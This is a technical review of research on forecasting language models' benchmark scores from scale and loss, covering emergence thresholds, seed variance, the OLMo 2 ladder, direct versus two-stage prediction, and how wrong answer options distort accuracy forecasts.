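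Du and colleagues make a good case that the thresholds on MMLU and C-Eval are not caused by the scoring, and Snell and colleagues also found a threshold on MMLU when they used a probability-based score. But the threshold on GSM8K may partly reflect the scoring. GSM8K solutions run to many tokens, so errors can multiply as Schaeffer and colleagues describe, and Du and colleagues did not rescore them with a continuous measure.

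Sudden improvements also occur in tasks where the natural measure is continuous. Daniels, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall*, trained small models on several interleaved series of numerical vectors, each with its own label. When a label reappeared, the model had to recall the right series and predict its next value. The squared error of this prediction stayed flat for more than 10 million training examples and then fell sharply. The models learned to predict the second value after a label much earlier in training, because the first value already shows which series has resumed. The researchers found a similar gap between the first and second tokens of translations by OLMo models, so a model can learn different parts of the same answer at different times.

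As evidence against thresholds, Berti and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Sun and Wang of thousands of models from a public leaderboard, which found no sharp transition on any of 12 benchmarks. However, the study compared models by size, and the models came from many developers. If each model family crosses a threshold at a different size, the average across families will rise gradually even if every family improves abruptly.

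### Why the value 2.2 does not carry over

A forecaster can't apply the 2.2 threshold to another company's model, because loss per token depends on the tokenizer. A model whose tokenizer used longer tokens would reach the same quality of prediction at a higher loss per token, so a forecaster waiting for 2.2 would expect the ability too late.

Loss also depends on the text used to measure it. A model with a loss of 1.0 on computer code and 2.33 on everything else would have an average loss of about 2.2 on a corpus with 10% code and about 1.93 on one with 30% code, though its MMLU score would be the same.

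Du and colleagues acknowledge both problems and suggest measuring all models on the same public text and correcting for vocabulary size. The losses are then comparable, but the thresholds can still differ between models. Snell and colleagues compared two versions of OpenLLaMA that differed only in their training text, and measured the loss of both on C4, a public collection of web pages. On MMLU and CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, version 2 began to improve at a higher C4 loss than version 1. A threshold therefore applies only to a particular training recipe, and a developer who changes the data has to estimate it again.

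### Differences between random seeds

Two training runs can also differ by chance. A model starts with random parameters and processes its training text in a random order, and a number called the seed determines both. Most scaling experiments use one seed for each model size, so they can't show how much the results depend on the seed.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained 200 small models of each size to add numbers, each with a different seed, and tested them on longer sums than any in the training data. At many sizes the runs split into a group that succeeded and a group that failed. The share of successes grew gradually with size, but a researcher who trained only one model per size might see a sudden jump if the run at one size failed and the run at the next succeeded. The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced accuracy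 with a continuous measure, the highest loss on any token of the answer.

Pretraining a large model from scratch 80 times would cost too much, so for MMLU the researchers took a Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters, reset its last attention layer and its output layer to random values, and trained it further on a mixture of news and MMLU questions. When MMLU questions made up 10% of the mixture, some of the 80 runs scored close to zero because they did not give a valid answer letter, while others scored 25% or more. The loss on the MMLU answers also formed separate clusters, but the distribution of training loss across the 80 runs had a single smooth peak. A forecaster who looked only at the training loss could not have seen that the runs had split.

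This is a problem for the claim that loss determines ability, but it is unclear how serious. The models were relearning an answer format after damage to their upper layers, which may not resemble normal pretraining. Model size also helped, since all 80 runs of a 1.5-billion-parameter model with the same mixture scored around chance or better.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found similar randomness in normal pretraining. The study used Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds for each. In one test, the models had to continue a repeated sequence of digits. Models of the same size learned to do this at very different points in training, and some of the smaller ones never did. Larger models learned it earlier on average, and all ten runs at each of the two largest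 sizes succeeded.

Baherwani and colleagues also looked for what changes inside a model at the jump. A model has many attention heads, which select the earlier tokens it uses for a prediction. They took the first checkpoint that could do a task and copied the attention patterns of 16 heads into the checkpoint just before it. This gave the earlier checkpoint most of the missing performance, so the jump was a real change in how the model worked, at least on the simple tasks they tested.

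Du and colleagues may have got such clean curves with one run per setting partly because they averaged over many questions. The MMLU test has 14,042 questions on many subjects, while Baherwani and colleagues mostly tested one prompt at a time. If a model learns many abilities at random times, its average score will be much steadier than its performance on any one of them. Averaging does not smooth out the effect of a skill that every question needs, such as giving a valid answer letter. Loss may therefore predict scores on broad exams better than it predicts a single dangerous skill.

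### Forecasting a threshold by fine-tuning

Snell and colleagues try to predict a threshold using only models that are still at chance. Their method relies on the finding that fine-tuning on a task moves its threshold to weaker models, and that more fine-tuning data moves it further. They describe performance with a flat line that bends upward at a loss E:

Perf = A·max(E − L, 0) + B

B is the score before the bend and A is the slope after it. They then assume that E depends on D, the number of fine-tuning examples:

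E(D) = k·(log D)^α + C

The forecaster fine-tunes checkpoints on different amounts of data, often starting from a few hundred examples, and fits both formulas together. The forecaster then sets D to the small number of solved examples in a normal prompt. The resulting E is the predicted threshold for a model without fine-tuning.

They tested this on MMLU, GSM8K, CommonsenseQA and CoLA, which measures whether a model can tell if a sentence is grammatical. They fitted the formulas to checkpoints of the 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model, which scored at or near chance, and used the 7- and 13-billion models to find the true thresholds. All four predictions were within 0.1 nats of the true threshold. To see how early the method works, they left out the strongest 3-billion checkpoints. The table compares the compute used to train the first model past the threshold with that of the strongest model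 needed for a successful forecast.

| Benchmark | How far ahead the forecast worked, in compute |
|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K | 3.9 times |
| CoLA | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9 times |

Snell and colleagues point out that OpenAI forecast GPT-4's abilities from models trained with as little as about a thousandth of the compute, but the small models already had those abilities to some degree. A forecast that reaches only four times ahead in compute might cover the step from one model to the next, but not two or three generations.

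Snell and colleagues chose benchmarks on which larger models were known to improve, so we can't tell from the results how often the method would predict a threshold that never appears. A margin of 0.1 nats is also generous, because a small difference in loss can correspond to a large difference in model size. They also forecast that Meta's LLaMA 2 models would begin to solve APPS, a set of difficult programming problems, at a loss about 0.15 nats below that of the 70-billion-parameter model. They estimated that reaching this loss would take a model of about 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion. Nobody could check the forecast, because Meta released no LLaMA 2 model of that size.

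It is also unclear why fine-tuning moves the threshold. It may speed up a change that pretraining would eventually have produced, or bring out an ability the model already has. Snell and colleagues do not settle which explanation is right, and they warn that the method may work less well for agents, which have to combine many skills.

### When every available model is at chance

If all of a developer's models score at chance, their scores show that any threshold lies at a lower loss than the models have reached, but not how much lower. For example, two S-shaped curves for a four-option test might both have a steepness k of 10, with midpoints at losses of 0.9 and 0.7 bits per byte. At a loss of 1.5, they predict accuracies of 25.2% and 25.0%. The sampling error is about 0.4 points even on a test with as many questions as MMLU, so the developer can't tell which curve is right. Yet at a loss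 of 1.0, the curves predict 45% and 29%.

Asking each question many times can reveal small improvements when random guessing almost never succeeds. Berti and colleagues describe PassUntil, a method by Hu and others that samples answers until one is correct and can therefore detect very low success rates. A model that solves a programming problem once in 10,000 attempts would score zero on a normal test, but repeated sampling can show whether that rate is rising. This is less useful for multiple-choice questions, where a model guessing among four options is right a quarter of the time.

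Du and colleagues caution that new thresholds may not appear at larger scales. A flat score therefore neither shows that an ability is coming nor rules it out. Their models' MMLU scores stayed flat until the threshold, so a model just short of the threshold for a dangerous ability could score no better than one far from it. Random variation between runs adds to the uncertainty, and near a threshold a forecaster would do better to give a probability than a single score.

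For a developer who plans to publish a model's weights, the threshold after fine-tuning may matter more than the one before it. Anyone with the weights can fine-tune the model, and Snell and colleagues found that this can produce an ability in a model that scored at chance when they only prompted it.

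## Forecasts checked against larger trained models

A curve can fit every model a developer has trained and still be wrong about the next one. Researchers therefore fit the two stages to small models only, forecast a larger model's score, and compare the forecast with its actual score. Judging the error requires knowing how much more compute the larger model used, because forecasts are much easier at twice the small models' compute than at 200 times.

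### Two forecasts from 2024

Gadre and colleagues, in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024), predicted the error rate averaged over 17 tests. They forecast a model's loss on C4 from its training scale, then used an exponential curve to convert that loss into the average error. One of their target models had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 138 billion tokens. They added a 1.4-billion-parameter model to their small runs to improve the forecasts of test error, which suggests that the other small models were too weak to show how accuracy would rise.

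Averaging has a clear advantage, because some of the tests they considered are tiny. One has 206 questions from the SAT English exam. A model with a true accuracy of 25% would typically score about 3 points too high or too low on it by luck, and averaging 17 tests of this size would cut that error to about 0.7 points. But an average can also hide bad forecasts, since a miss in one direction on one test offsets a miss in the other direction on another. (Lourie, Hu and Cho later examined 46 of the tests one by one and found that only a minority scaled predictably.)

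*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta forecast its largest Llama 3 model's accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of hard school science questions. Meta trained small models with between 6 × 10^18 and 10^22 operations each. It fitted a linear relation between training compute and the loss on the correct answers, and then a sigmoid from that loss to accuracy. To extend the sigmoid to stronger models, Meta added its older Llama 2 models, which had used more compute than the small models.

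Meta had trained the Llama 2 models on a different mix of text and with a different tokenizer, so the fit assumes that both generations follow the same curve from answer loss to accuracy. Normalizing the loss for answer length removes part of the tokenizer problem but doesn't correct for the change of text, and Snell and colleagues found that two versions of OpenLLaMA trained on different text began to improve at different losses. Meta describes its method as accurate but showed the result only for ARC-Challenge, and one test is too few to show how often the method works.

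### The OLMo 2 ladder

Bhagia and colleagues wanted to forecast scores on individual tests using much less compute. The two earlier projects had each trained many small models to find the best balance of parameters and text at every budget. Bhagia and colleagues skipped this search. They trained a "ladder" of models in four sizes (190 million, 370 million, 760 million and 1.3 billion parameters), training each size once at each of 20, 40, 100 and 200 tokens per parameter. All 16 models had the same kind of architecture and the same data mix as the larger target models.

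The targets were the OLMo 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, trained on about 4 and 5 trillion tokens. Together the 16 small ladder runs took 5.2 × 10^21 operations, less than 1% of what the two targets took. The 7B model used about 80 times the compute of the biggest ladder run, and the 13B model about 200 times. Both targets also trained on far more tokens per parameter than any ladder model, roughly 570 for the 7B and 380 for the 13B.

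In the first stage, Bhagia and colleagues fitted Hoffmann and colleagues' formula to the task loss of the 16 finished models, after averaging each model's last five checkpoints to reduce noise. For MMLU, the fit gave A = 38.07 and α = 0.23 for the number of parameters, B = 100.09 and β = 0.24 for the amount of text, and a floor of E = 0.45.

The 7B model has 6.89 billion parameters and was trained on 3.95 trillion tokens, so A/N^α is 0.208 and B/D^β is 0.095. Adding these two terms to the floor gives a forecast task loss of 0.753 bits per byte.

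For the second stage they had about 1,400 pairs of loss and accuracy from checkpoints. They discarded the first 10% of each run, where scores are erratic, and smoothed the rest. They also added one artificial point, with a loss of 0 and an accuracy of 100%, because the ladder models are too weak on some tests to show where the curve ends. The MMLU curve is:

Acc(L) = 1.00 − 0.74/(1 + exp(−4.83(L − 0.62)))

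A loss of 0.753 gives an accuracy of 51.5%. The model scored about 49%, and Bhagia and colleagues' own forecast was only 0.6 points off. Rounding can account for the difference between the two forecasts, because the published constants have two decimal places. If α were 0.225 instead of 0.23, the 51.5% forecast would fall to 49.6%. Such a small change in α matters because N is in the billions.

The table gives the errors for all eight tests in percentage points. It also includes a second version of the forecast, in which Bhagia and colleagues replaced task loss with ordinary loss on held-out text from C4. The questions in PIQA are about everyday physical situations, those in Social IQa are about social situations, and those in OpenBookQA and the two ARC tests are about science.

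| Test | Questions | Error through task loss (7B, 13B) | Error through C4 loss (7B, 13B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 14,042 | 0.6, 0.3 | 1.1, 2.6 |
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 1.2, 2.1 | 3.7, 4.7 |
| PIQA | 1,838 | 0.8, 0.9 | 0.6, 1.2 |
| Social IQa | 1,954 | 1.2, 1.7 | 3.7, 4.7 |
| CommonsenseQA | 1,221 | 3.1, 3.5 | 4.2, 5.2 |
| OpenBookQA | 500 | 5.2, 3.7 | 1.0, 5.1 |
| ARC-Easy | 2,376 | 8.0, 10.0 | 1.0, 1.7 |
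| ARC-Challenge | 1,172 | 10.4, 11.1 | 0.9, 2.5 |

Forecasts using task loss were within about 2 points of the actual scores on MMLU, HellaSwag, PIQA and Social IQa for both target models. The average error over all eight tests was 3.8 points for the 7B model and 4.2 for the 13B. The two ARC tests raised the average a lot, because the models scored 8 to 11 points higher on them than forecast.

Bhagia and colleagues recommend task loss, although C4 loss had a lower average error, about 2 points for the 7B model and a little over 3 for the 13B. Almost all of this advantage comes from ARC. They give more weight to MMLU and HellaSwag, which have by far the most questions and on which task loss was clearly more accurate. They also suspect that C4 happens to resemble some of the tests, in which case its loss might predict poorly on a test from another field. A third version, with a loss that also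 counts the wrong answers, did much worse on MMLU and HellaSwag. Because they tried all these versions on the same two models, the best result for each test makes the method look somewhat more accurate than it is.

A developer can't shrink the ladder much further without losing accuracy. When the ladder used only 0.1% of the 7B model's compute instead of 3.2%, the error in the MMLU forecast rose from 1.3% to about 12% of the true score. Adding larger models to the ladder improved forecasts more than training the small ones for longer. Bhagia and colleagues used the same 16 models to forecast the scores of OLMo 2 32B, which used more than 200 times the compute of the whole ladder. The forecasts for HellaSwag, PIQA and Social IQa were still within 3 points, but errors were larger overall and the ARC forecasts were again poor.

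All these scores come from ranked classification. The ladder could not forecast scores when the models had to pick a letter instead, because its models guess. The 7B model's scores began to climb steeply around step 70,000 of 928,000, and the 13B model's around step 20,000 of 596,000. For each model, the climb came at the same point on every test, which suggests that the model was learning to answer by letter rather than learning the separate subjects. Bhagia and colleagues forecast the final letter scores on MMLU to within 0.4 points, but only by fitting the second stage to the target models' own checkpoints, which required about half of the 7B run and a quarter of the 13B run.

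### Which forecasts to trust

An average error of 4 points is of limited use to a developer who doesn't know whether a given test will behave like MMLU or like ARC. Bhagia and colleagues looked for a warning sign they could measure before training the target model. They measured how much the task loss of the largest ladder model with the longest training run varied over its last ten checkpoints. A model hardly changes in that time, so the variation is mostly noise. On a noisy test, the points used to fit the curves are less reliable, and the target model's score is harder to predict.

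They compared this noise with the error of the second stage alone, which they measured by entering the target model's true task loss into the fitted curve. Across ten tests, the correlation between noise and error was 0.82 for the 7B model and 0.86 for the 13B. HellaSwag and MMLU had little noise and small errors, while WinoGrande had the most noise and the largest error.

The link between checkpoint noise and forecast error is weaker than these correlations suggest, because it depends heavily on WinoGrande, which Bhagia and colleagues left out of their eight main tests for being too noisy. Without WinoGrande, the correlation for the 7B model drops to about 0.33. With all ten tests included, it is still only about 0.32 if we use the error of the complete two-stage forecast, which is the error a developer cares about. Checkpoint noise takes little effort to measure and is worth reporting,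 but a test without much noise can still have a bad forecast. ARC-Challenge had only moderate noise but the worst complete forecast of all.

The number of questions in a benchmark also matters. OpenBookQA has only 500, so its scores have a sampling error of about 2 points that no forecasting method can remove.

On ARC, much of the error arose in the first stage. The forecast task loss for the 7B model was 7% too high on ARC-Challenge and 13% too high on ARC-Easy, so the accuracy forecasts were too low. The fitted exponent on the number of parameters may explain this. It was 0.79 for ARC-Challenge, compared with 0.23 for MMLU. With such a high exponent, the part of the loss due to limited model size shrinks quickly as models grow. According to the formula, it was only about 0.045 bits per byte at 1.3 billion parameters, so a larger model could lower its loss by at most that much through its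 size. For MMLU, the same term was about 0.31 at 1.3 billion parameters. With only four model sizes to fit, a little noise could easily produce a wrong exponent, and its effect would grow with the size of the target model.

### Direct prediction against two stages

If errors in loss can do this much damage, a forecaster might prefer to leave loss out. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, by researchers at Apple, argues for doing so. They ran 130 training experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters, on a mixture of web text, code and mathematics, and tested them on 12 benchmarks. Their law for direct prediction is:

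−ln Q = A/C^α

C is the training compute, and A and α are constants fitted separately for each benchmark. Q is accuracy, rescaled on multiple-choice tests so that chance counts as 0 and a perfect score as 1:

Q = (accuracy − chance)/(1 − chance)

Suppose a model scores 43.8% on a test with four options. Its Q is 0.25, and −ln Q is 1.39. If α is 0.2, ten times the compute multiplies −ln Q by 10^−0.2, or 0.63, which reduces it to 0.87. Q is then 0.42 and accuracy is 56%. Another factor of ten brings accuracy to 68%. Over a wide enough range, the curve has the same S shape as a sigmoid, but it has only two constants to fit. OpenAI had earlier extrapolated a similar power law to predict GPT-4's success rate on HumanEval, a set of programming problems.

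The Apple team fitted this law to models trained with up to 6 × 10^21 operations and forecast the results of models trained with up to 6.7 times as many. They did the same with a more flexible direct curve and with two versions of two-stage prediction, one using a straight line from loss to accuracy and the other a sigmoid. The table gives the errors in percentage points, averaged over all benchmarks. The middle column is the root-mean-square error on the models used for fitting, which gives extra weight to large misses. The last column is the plain average error on the larger models.

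| Method | Error on the small models | Error on the larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, power law | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| Direct, flexible curve | 0.7 | 2.0 |
| Two-stage, straight line | 2.3 | 4.4 |
| Two-stage, sigmoid | 1.7 | 4.7 |

Both direct methods clearly forecast better, and on average they also had smaller errors on the small models. The Apple team reports that the two-stage curves often fitted the small models more closely and still failed on the larger ones. On ARC-Challenge, for example, the sigmoid version fitted better than the flexible direct curve but forecast worse. Since the averages show the opposite, these cases don't support a general warning against judging a method by its fit.

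They attribute the difference to compounding errors across the two stages. In the ladder results, the errors compound on some tasks but not on others. On ARC-Challenge, the forecast loss for the 7B model was off by 7.0%, the second stage alone was off by 7.6%, and the two together were off by 16.9%. On Social IQa, the two stages were off by 4.3% and 4.7%, but the errors partly cancelled and the complete forecast was off by 2.0%. On CommonsenseQA, an 11.7% error in loss led to a 4.2% error in accuracy, because the curve from loss to accuracy is shallow there.

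Bhagia and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion about direct prediction. They combined the two stages into one formula that predicts accuracy from N and D, and report average errors of more than 30 points for both targets. The two studies differ in almost every choice that could affect the result.

| | OLMo 2 ladder | Apple study |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the target, in compute | about 80 and 200 times the largest small run | up to 6.7 times |
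| Inputs to the direct formula | parameters and tokens | compute, at 20 tokens per parameter |
| Direct formula | a sigmoid around a power law, with 7 constants | a power law for −ln Q, with 2 constants |
| Tests | 8, all ranked classification | 12, including free-form answers and code |
| Scores near chance | kept | dropped if less than 5 points above chance |
| Error of direct prediction | over 30 points | 1.5 points |
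| Error of two-stage prediction | 3.8 and 4.2 points | 4.4 and 4.7 points |

Two-stage prediction did about equally well in both studies, so their results differ almost entirely on the direct forecasts. The most likely cause is the direct formula itself. Bhagia and colleagues had to fit its seven constants to 16 finished models, because the 1,400 checkpoint pairs can't be used in the same way to fit a formula that skips the loss step. Many different sets of constants fit 16 points about equally well but give different forecasts at 200 times the compute. For CommonsenseQA, model size had no effect in the fitted formula.

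The figure of 30 points is also misleading about the typical test. Bhagia and colleagues write in their appendix that direct prediction was worse than two-stage prediction on only four of the eight tests. It must have been about as good or better on the other four, so a few very inaccurate forecasts account for most of the average. They concluded that direct prediction was less robust, which is fair for their formula but doesn't show that direct prediction fails in general.

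The choice of inputs made the Apple team's task easier. At 20 tokens per parameter, the amount of compute fixes both the model size and the amount of text, so one number describes the whole run. The ladder had to separate the effects of size and text, because its targets had far more text per parameter. However, a simple direct formula can handle both. The Apple team also tried:

−ln Q = A/N^α + B/D^β

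The formula's four constants were fitted without the runs that used the most compute or any runs with 160 tokens per parameter. The fitted formula then forecast the excluded runs with an average error of 1.8 points. A similar formula for repeated attempts predicted how often models would solve a HumanEval problem at least once in k tries, with an average error of 2.8 points on runs and numbers of attempts outside the fitted range.

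Dropping the scores near chance probably helped too, because otherwise the formula would partly fit the noise from lucky and unlucky guesses. The Apple team also measured the chance level with ten very small models and fixed it in advance, along with a ceiling of 100%. Because they dropped the scores near chance, their law can't be fitted until models score at least 5 points above chance. They found that forecasts become reliable only beyond a certain amount of compute, which differs between tests. Direct prediction therefore has no advantage over two-stage prediction for an ability that no existing model has.

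The choice of tests may have disadvantaged the two-stage method. In ranked classification, researchers decide whether the model is right partly from its loss on the right answer. In programming problems, the loss on the reference solution plays no part in that decision, since a program can work perfectly without resembling the reference. The Apple team notes that it isn't obvious which loss to use for such tests.

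These two studies don't show which method is better at a distance of 200 times. To find out, researchers would need to fit a direct law with two to four constants to a ladder like OLMo 2's, using the same tests and the same treatment of near-chance scores as the two-stage method. Until then, a developer who keeps the recipe fixed and already has small models scoring well above chance has good reason to make a direct forecast alongside the two-stage one, and to place little confidence in either if they disagree widely.

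*Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) provides some further evidence that the conversion to accuracy is the harder part. The researchers fitted formulas to 85 checkpoints of models with fewer than a billion parameters, then forecast the performance of models trained on much more text per parameter. A formula for the task loss, adjusted for repeated attempts, was off by 2.8%, while one that went on to predict the success rate was off by 8.4%. The two percentages measure different quantities, and none of the models was large, so the result only modestly supports forecasting loss.

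### A forecast of 22 tests

One forecast shows how well the two-stage method can do over a moderate distance. In *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026) studied models that grow during training by copying some of their own layers. They wanted to train one that would match GPT-3 13B on CORE, a collection of 22 tests, and used the forecast to choose its size.

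CORE rescales accuracy on each test as the Apple team did, so that chance is 0 and a perfect score is 1, then averages the results over the 22 tests.

The researchers left five tests out of the fits, because standard models scored too close to chance on them or did not improve steadily with training. For each of the other 17, they forecast the loss on the correct answers from compute:

B(C) = E + A(C/10^18)^−α

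They then converted this loss into a score above chance with a sigmoid that runs from 0 to 1:

score = 1/(1 + exp(sB − m))

The sigmoid has only two constants to fit, s and m, because the floor and the ceiling are fixed. The final step multiplies the average of the 17 scores by 0.869, a factor fitted on the small models, to estimate the score on all 22 tests.

The small models used between 10^18 and about 10^20 operations. The target, which grew from 5 to 7.4 billion parameters, used 8 times as many as the largest of them. The forecast CORE score was 0.3837, and the actual score was 0.3865. Changing the solved examples in the prompts moves the actual score by about 0.0015, so the forecast error was only about twice this variation.

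The researchers made this forecast without using pretraining loss, which they predicted separately. Pretraining loss came out 0.03 lower than predicted, while the average loss on the correct answers was within 0.002 of its forecast. The growing models also tended to have a slightly lower answer loss than other models with the same pretraining loss. A forecast based on pretraining loss might therefore have been less accurate, but the researchers did not try one.

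The result is impressive, but it covers one model, at an extrapolation distance where the Apple team's direct law also did well. Like Gadre and colleagues' forecast, it concerns an average, in which errors on individual tests can cancel out. It gives a developer reason to expect a good estimate of general ability, but much less reason to trust the forecast for any one of the 22 tests.

### Replacing the average loss

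Other work from 2026 also uses an intermediate measurement but looks for a better one than loss. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* starts from solutions to the test questions written by human experts or a strong model. The researchers feed each solution through the model being studied and, at each token, record measures such as whether that token was among the model's five most probable, its rank, and how uncertain the model was. They can also give some tokens, such as rare ones, more weight. Ten measures and eight ways of weighting make 80 possible metrics.

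Such metrics can behave quite differently from loss. If a model gives one token in a solution a probability of one in a million, that token adds 13.8 nats to the total loss and can outweigh dozens of good predictions. The same token counts as only one miss in a metric that tracks how often the expert's token is among the model's five most likely. The solutions are also about the task, whereas general validation text may have little to do with it.

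The researchers used checkpoints from the first 80,000 steps of OLMo 3 7B's training to forecast its scores on ten tests at step 1.4 million, about 18 times as far into training. The average error was 2.4 points with the new metrics, 5.9 with loss on general web text and 5.5 with compute. On HellaSwag, the error was 0.3 points with the new metric and 9.4 with loss.

The new metrics' advantage was uneven. They had the smallest error on only five of the ten tests, and on ARC-Easy they were off by 4.9 points, compared with 0.1 for loss. For each test, the researchers could also choose whichever of 80 metrics extrapolated best within the early checkpoints, while loss offered them no such choice. And the forecast covered only a single training run, so it doesn't show that the metrics work from small models to large ones.

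The researchers did compare small models with larger ones to study a different question, how to choose training text. Using an existing set of models trained on 25 collections of text, they tried to predict from models of 4 to 90 million parameters which collections would produce the best 1-billion-parameter models. With the smallest models, which took about a hundred-thousandth of the large model's compute, their best metric ranked more than 85% of pairs correctly. Ranking the collections equally well by the small models' own test scores took roughly 10,000 times more compute. Ranking is easier than forecasting a score, but the result shows that very weak models can contain information that doesn't appear in their test scores.

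*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* replaces fixed curves with a small neural network, with 19.5 million parameters, that forecasts the accuracy of language models. The network receives a model's scores so far, the amount of compute between them and, instead of an average loss, the probabilities the model gives to 256,000 individual tokens of a validation text. The researchers trained it on data from 144 public training runs, covering six model sizes and 24 collections of text, with scores on 66 tests.

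The researchers then gave the forecasting model the first 20% of each new training run and used it to forecast the rest. Its average error was 1.99 points, compared with 3.56 for a sigmoid curve that predicts accuracy from average loss. The new runs included Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters, although the largest model in its training data had 1 billion. It also gives a range for each forecast, and its 80% ranges contained the true score 77.6% of the time, so a developer can use them to see when a forecast is uncertain.

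The sigmoid had an advantage in this comparison because the researchers supplied the true future loss, so only the second stage of prediction was needed. It was also at a disadvantage because a single curve for each test was used for models trained on 24 different collections of text, while Bhagia and colleagues fitted their curves to one recipe. The sigmoid's error was about four times as large on Pythia and another model with an unfamiliar architecture as on new runs of a familiar recipe. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence against using one curve for many recipes than against two-stage prediction within one recipe.

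To find the source of the improvement, the researchers also trained versions of the network with less information. A version given only past scores achieved about 90% of the reduction in error. Adding the average probability of the validation tokens did not help, and the token-by-token probabilities accounted for the remaining 10%. So once a training run is under way, its early scores are much more useful for forecasting than its average loss. But a developer has those scores only after completing a fifth of the run, so this method can't help decide whether to start it.

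## Why probability on wrong answers disturbs the forecast

Task loss measures only the probability a model gives to the correct answer, but a multiple-choice score also depends on the probabilities it gives to the wrong ones. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues argue in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) that this is a major reason scores are harder to predict than loss.

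They tested five families of open models on 12 multiple-choice benchmarks, including ARC, HellaSwag and MMLU, and recorded scores for each question as well as the averages. Pythia and Cerebras-GPT include models of many sizes, from about 100 million parameters or fewer up to 12 or 13 billion. For each of the other three families (OLMo, INCITE and LLM360), they mainly tested a 7-billion-parameter model at different points in its training. INCITE's results differed a little from the rest, and they suspect its training text contained benchmark questions.

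### From probability to score

For a single question, the calculation starts with the log-likelihood of the correct option, which is its loss with the sign reversed. Taking the exponential gives a probability:

p_vocab(correct) = exp(−ℓ(correct))

Here ℓ is the loss on the option's text. The subscript "vocab" means that the option shares the total probability with everything else the model could write using its whole vocabulary, so its probability is usually small.

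The next step ignores all text except the listed options and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1:

p_choices(correct) = p_vocab(correct) / Σ p_vocab(option i)

The sum includes all the options, right and wrong. These shares determine the question's score. Accuracy is 1 if the correct option has the largest share and 0 otherwise. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the shares and the ideal result (1 for the correct option, 0 for the others), so a lower score is better.

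An invented example shows how the loss and the score can move in opposite directions.

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct option | 0.020 | 0.040 |
| Probabilities of the wrong options | 0.010, 0.005, 0.005 | 0.050, 0.005, 0.005 |
| Loss on the correct option (nats) | 3.91 | 3.22 |
| Share of the correct option | 50% | 40% |
| Accuracy | 1 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.34 | 0.62 |

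The larger model assigns the correct option twice the probability that the smaller model does, so its loss is lower. But it assigns one of the wrong options five times the probability that the smaller model does, and that option now ranks first. A forecaster who looked only at the loss would expect the larger model to do better on this question.

This can easily happen because test writers try to make wrong options sound plausible. A model that has learned more about a subject may give a higher probability to any plausible sentence about it, including false ones.

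The correct option's share of the probability doesn't fully determine accuracy. With four options, a share above 50% guarantees a right answer and a share below 25% guarantees a wrong one. In between, the result depends on how the model divides the rest among the wrong options.

Options also differ in length, and a longer text is less probable because it has more tokens, so researchers often correct for length. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026), for example, selects the option with the highest probability after normalizing for its number of characters. This correction changes which option is selected in some close cases, but the selection still depends on the probabilities of the wrong options as well as the right one.

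### How much predictability each step costs

For each question, Schaeffer and colleagues calculated the correlation between training compute and score across the models of a family, then counted the questions with a correlation above 0.75. On ARC-Challenge, about 90% of questions met this threshold in every family when the score was the log-likelihood of the correct option. Converting log-likelihoods to probabilities didn't change the rank correlations, because it keeps the models in the same order. When the probabilities were restricted to the listed options, only about 40% of questions met the threshold. Using the Brier score instead changed little, but using accuracy lowered the correlations further.

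The other benchmarks showed similar patterns. Schaeffer and colleagues summarized the correlations in four ways, including the mean and the median, and checked whether the measures came out in the expected order for each benchmark and family. The order held in at least 82.4% of cases with Pearson's linear correlation, 85.6% with Spearman's rank correlation and 90.4% with Kendall's rank correlation.

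The final drop, from shares to accuracy, occurs partly because accuracy on a single question can only be 0 or 1. If only the largest of ten models gets a question right, accuracy never falls as compute increases, but the Spearman correlation between the two is only 0.52. This doesn't explain the larger drop, from 90% to 40%, because shares can take any value between 0 and 1.

Schaeffer and colleagues measured correlations with compute. They did not test forecasts by fitting curves to small models and checking them against larger ones, and they name this as a limitation. Their results show where the relationship with scale weakens, but not how much forecast error this causes.

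*To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) provides separate evidence that the wrong options matter. It studied how the benefit of looking up documents depends on a model's size and amount of pretraining, and fitted the same formula to the perplexity of the correct answer and to the error rate on six multiple-choice benchmarks. The two fits were about equally good, with average errors of 6.29% and 6.30%. But on five of the six benchmarks, larger and more heavily pretrained models gained more from looking things up when measured by error rate and less when measured by perplexity. The Brier score mostly agreed with the error rate, which suggests that the reversal comes from including the wrong options rather than from scoring each answer as simply right or wrong.

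### Why averaging and the Brier score do not solve it

Schaeffer and colleagues argue that fluctuations on single questions do not cancel out over a whole benchmark, because equal increases and decreases in a wrong option's probability do not change accuracy by equal amounts.

Suppose that on every question, a model gives the correct option a probability of 0.040 and the closest wrong option 0.020, so it answers every question correctly. In the next model, the correct option stays at 0.040, while the wrong option's probability triples on half the questions and falls to a third on the other half. The average log-likelihoods of both options are unchanged. But tripling raises the wrong option to 0.060, above the correct option, so the model gets those questions wrong. The decreases can't make up for this because the model already answered the other questions correctly. Accuracy falls from 100%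 to 50%. Testing on more questions would make the estimate of 50% more precise but wouldn't remove the drop.

Knowing the total probability on the wrong options isn't enough to tell whether the model answers correctly either. Suppose the correct option has a probability of 0.040 and three wrong ones have a total of 0.060. The model is right if the wrong options have 0.020 each, but wrong if one of them has 0.050. In both cases, the loss on the correct option is 3.22 nats and its share of the probability on the four options is 40%. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore conclude that predicting accuracy from wrong options requires predicting their probabilities for each question.

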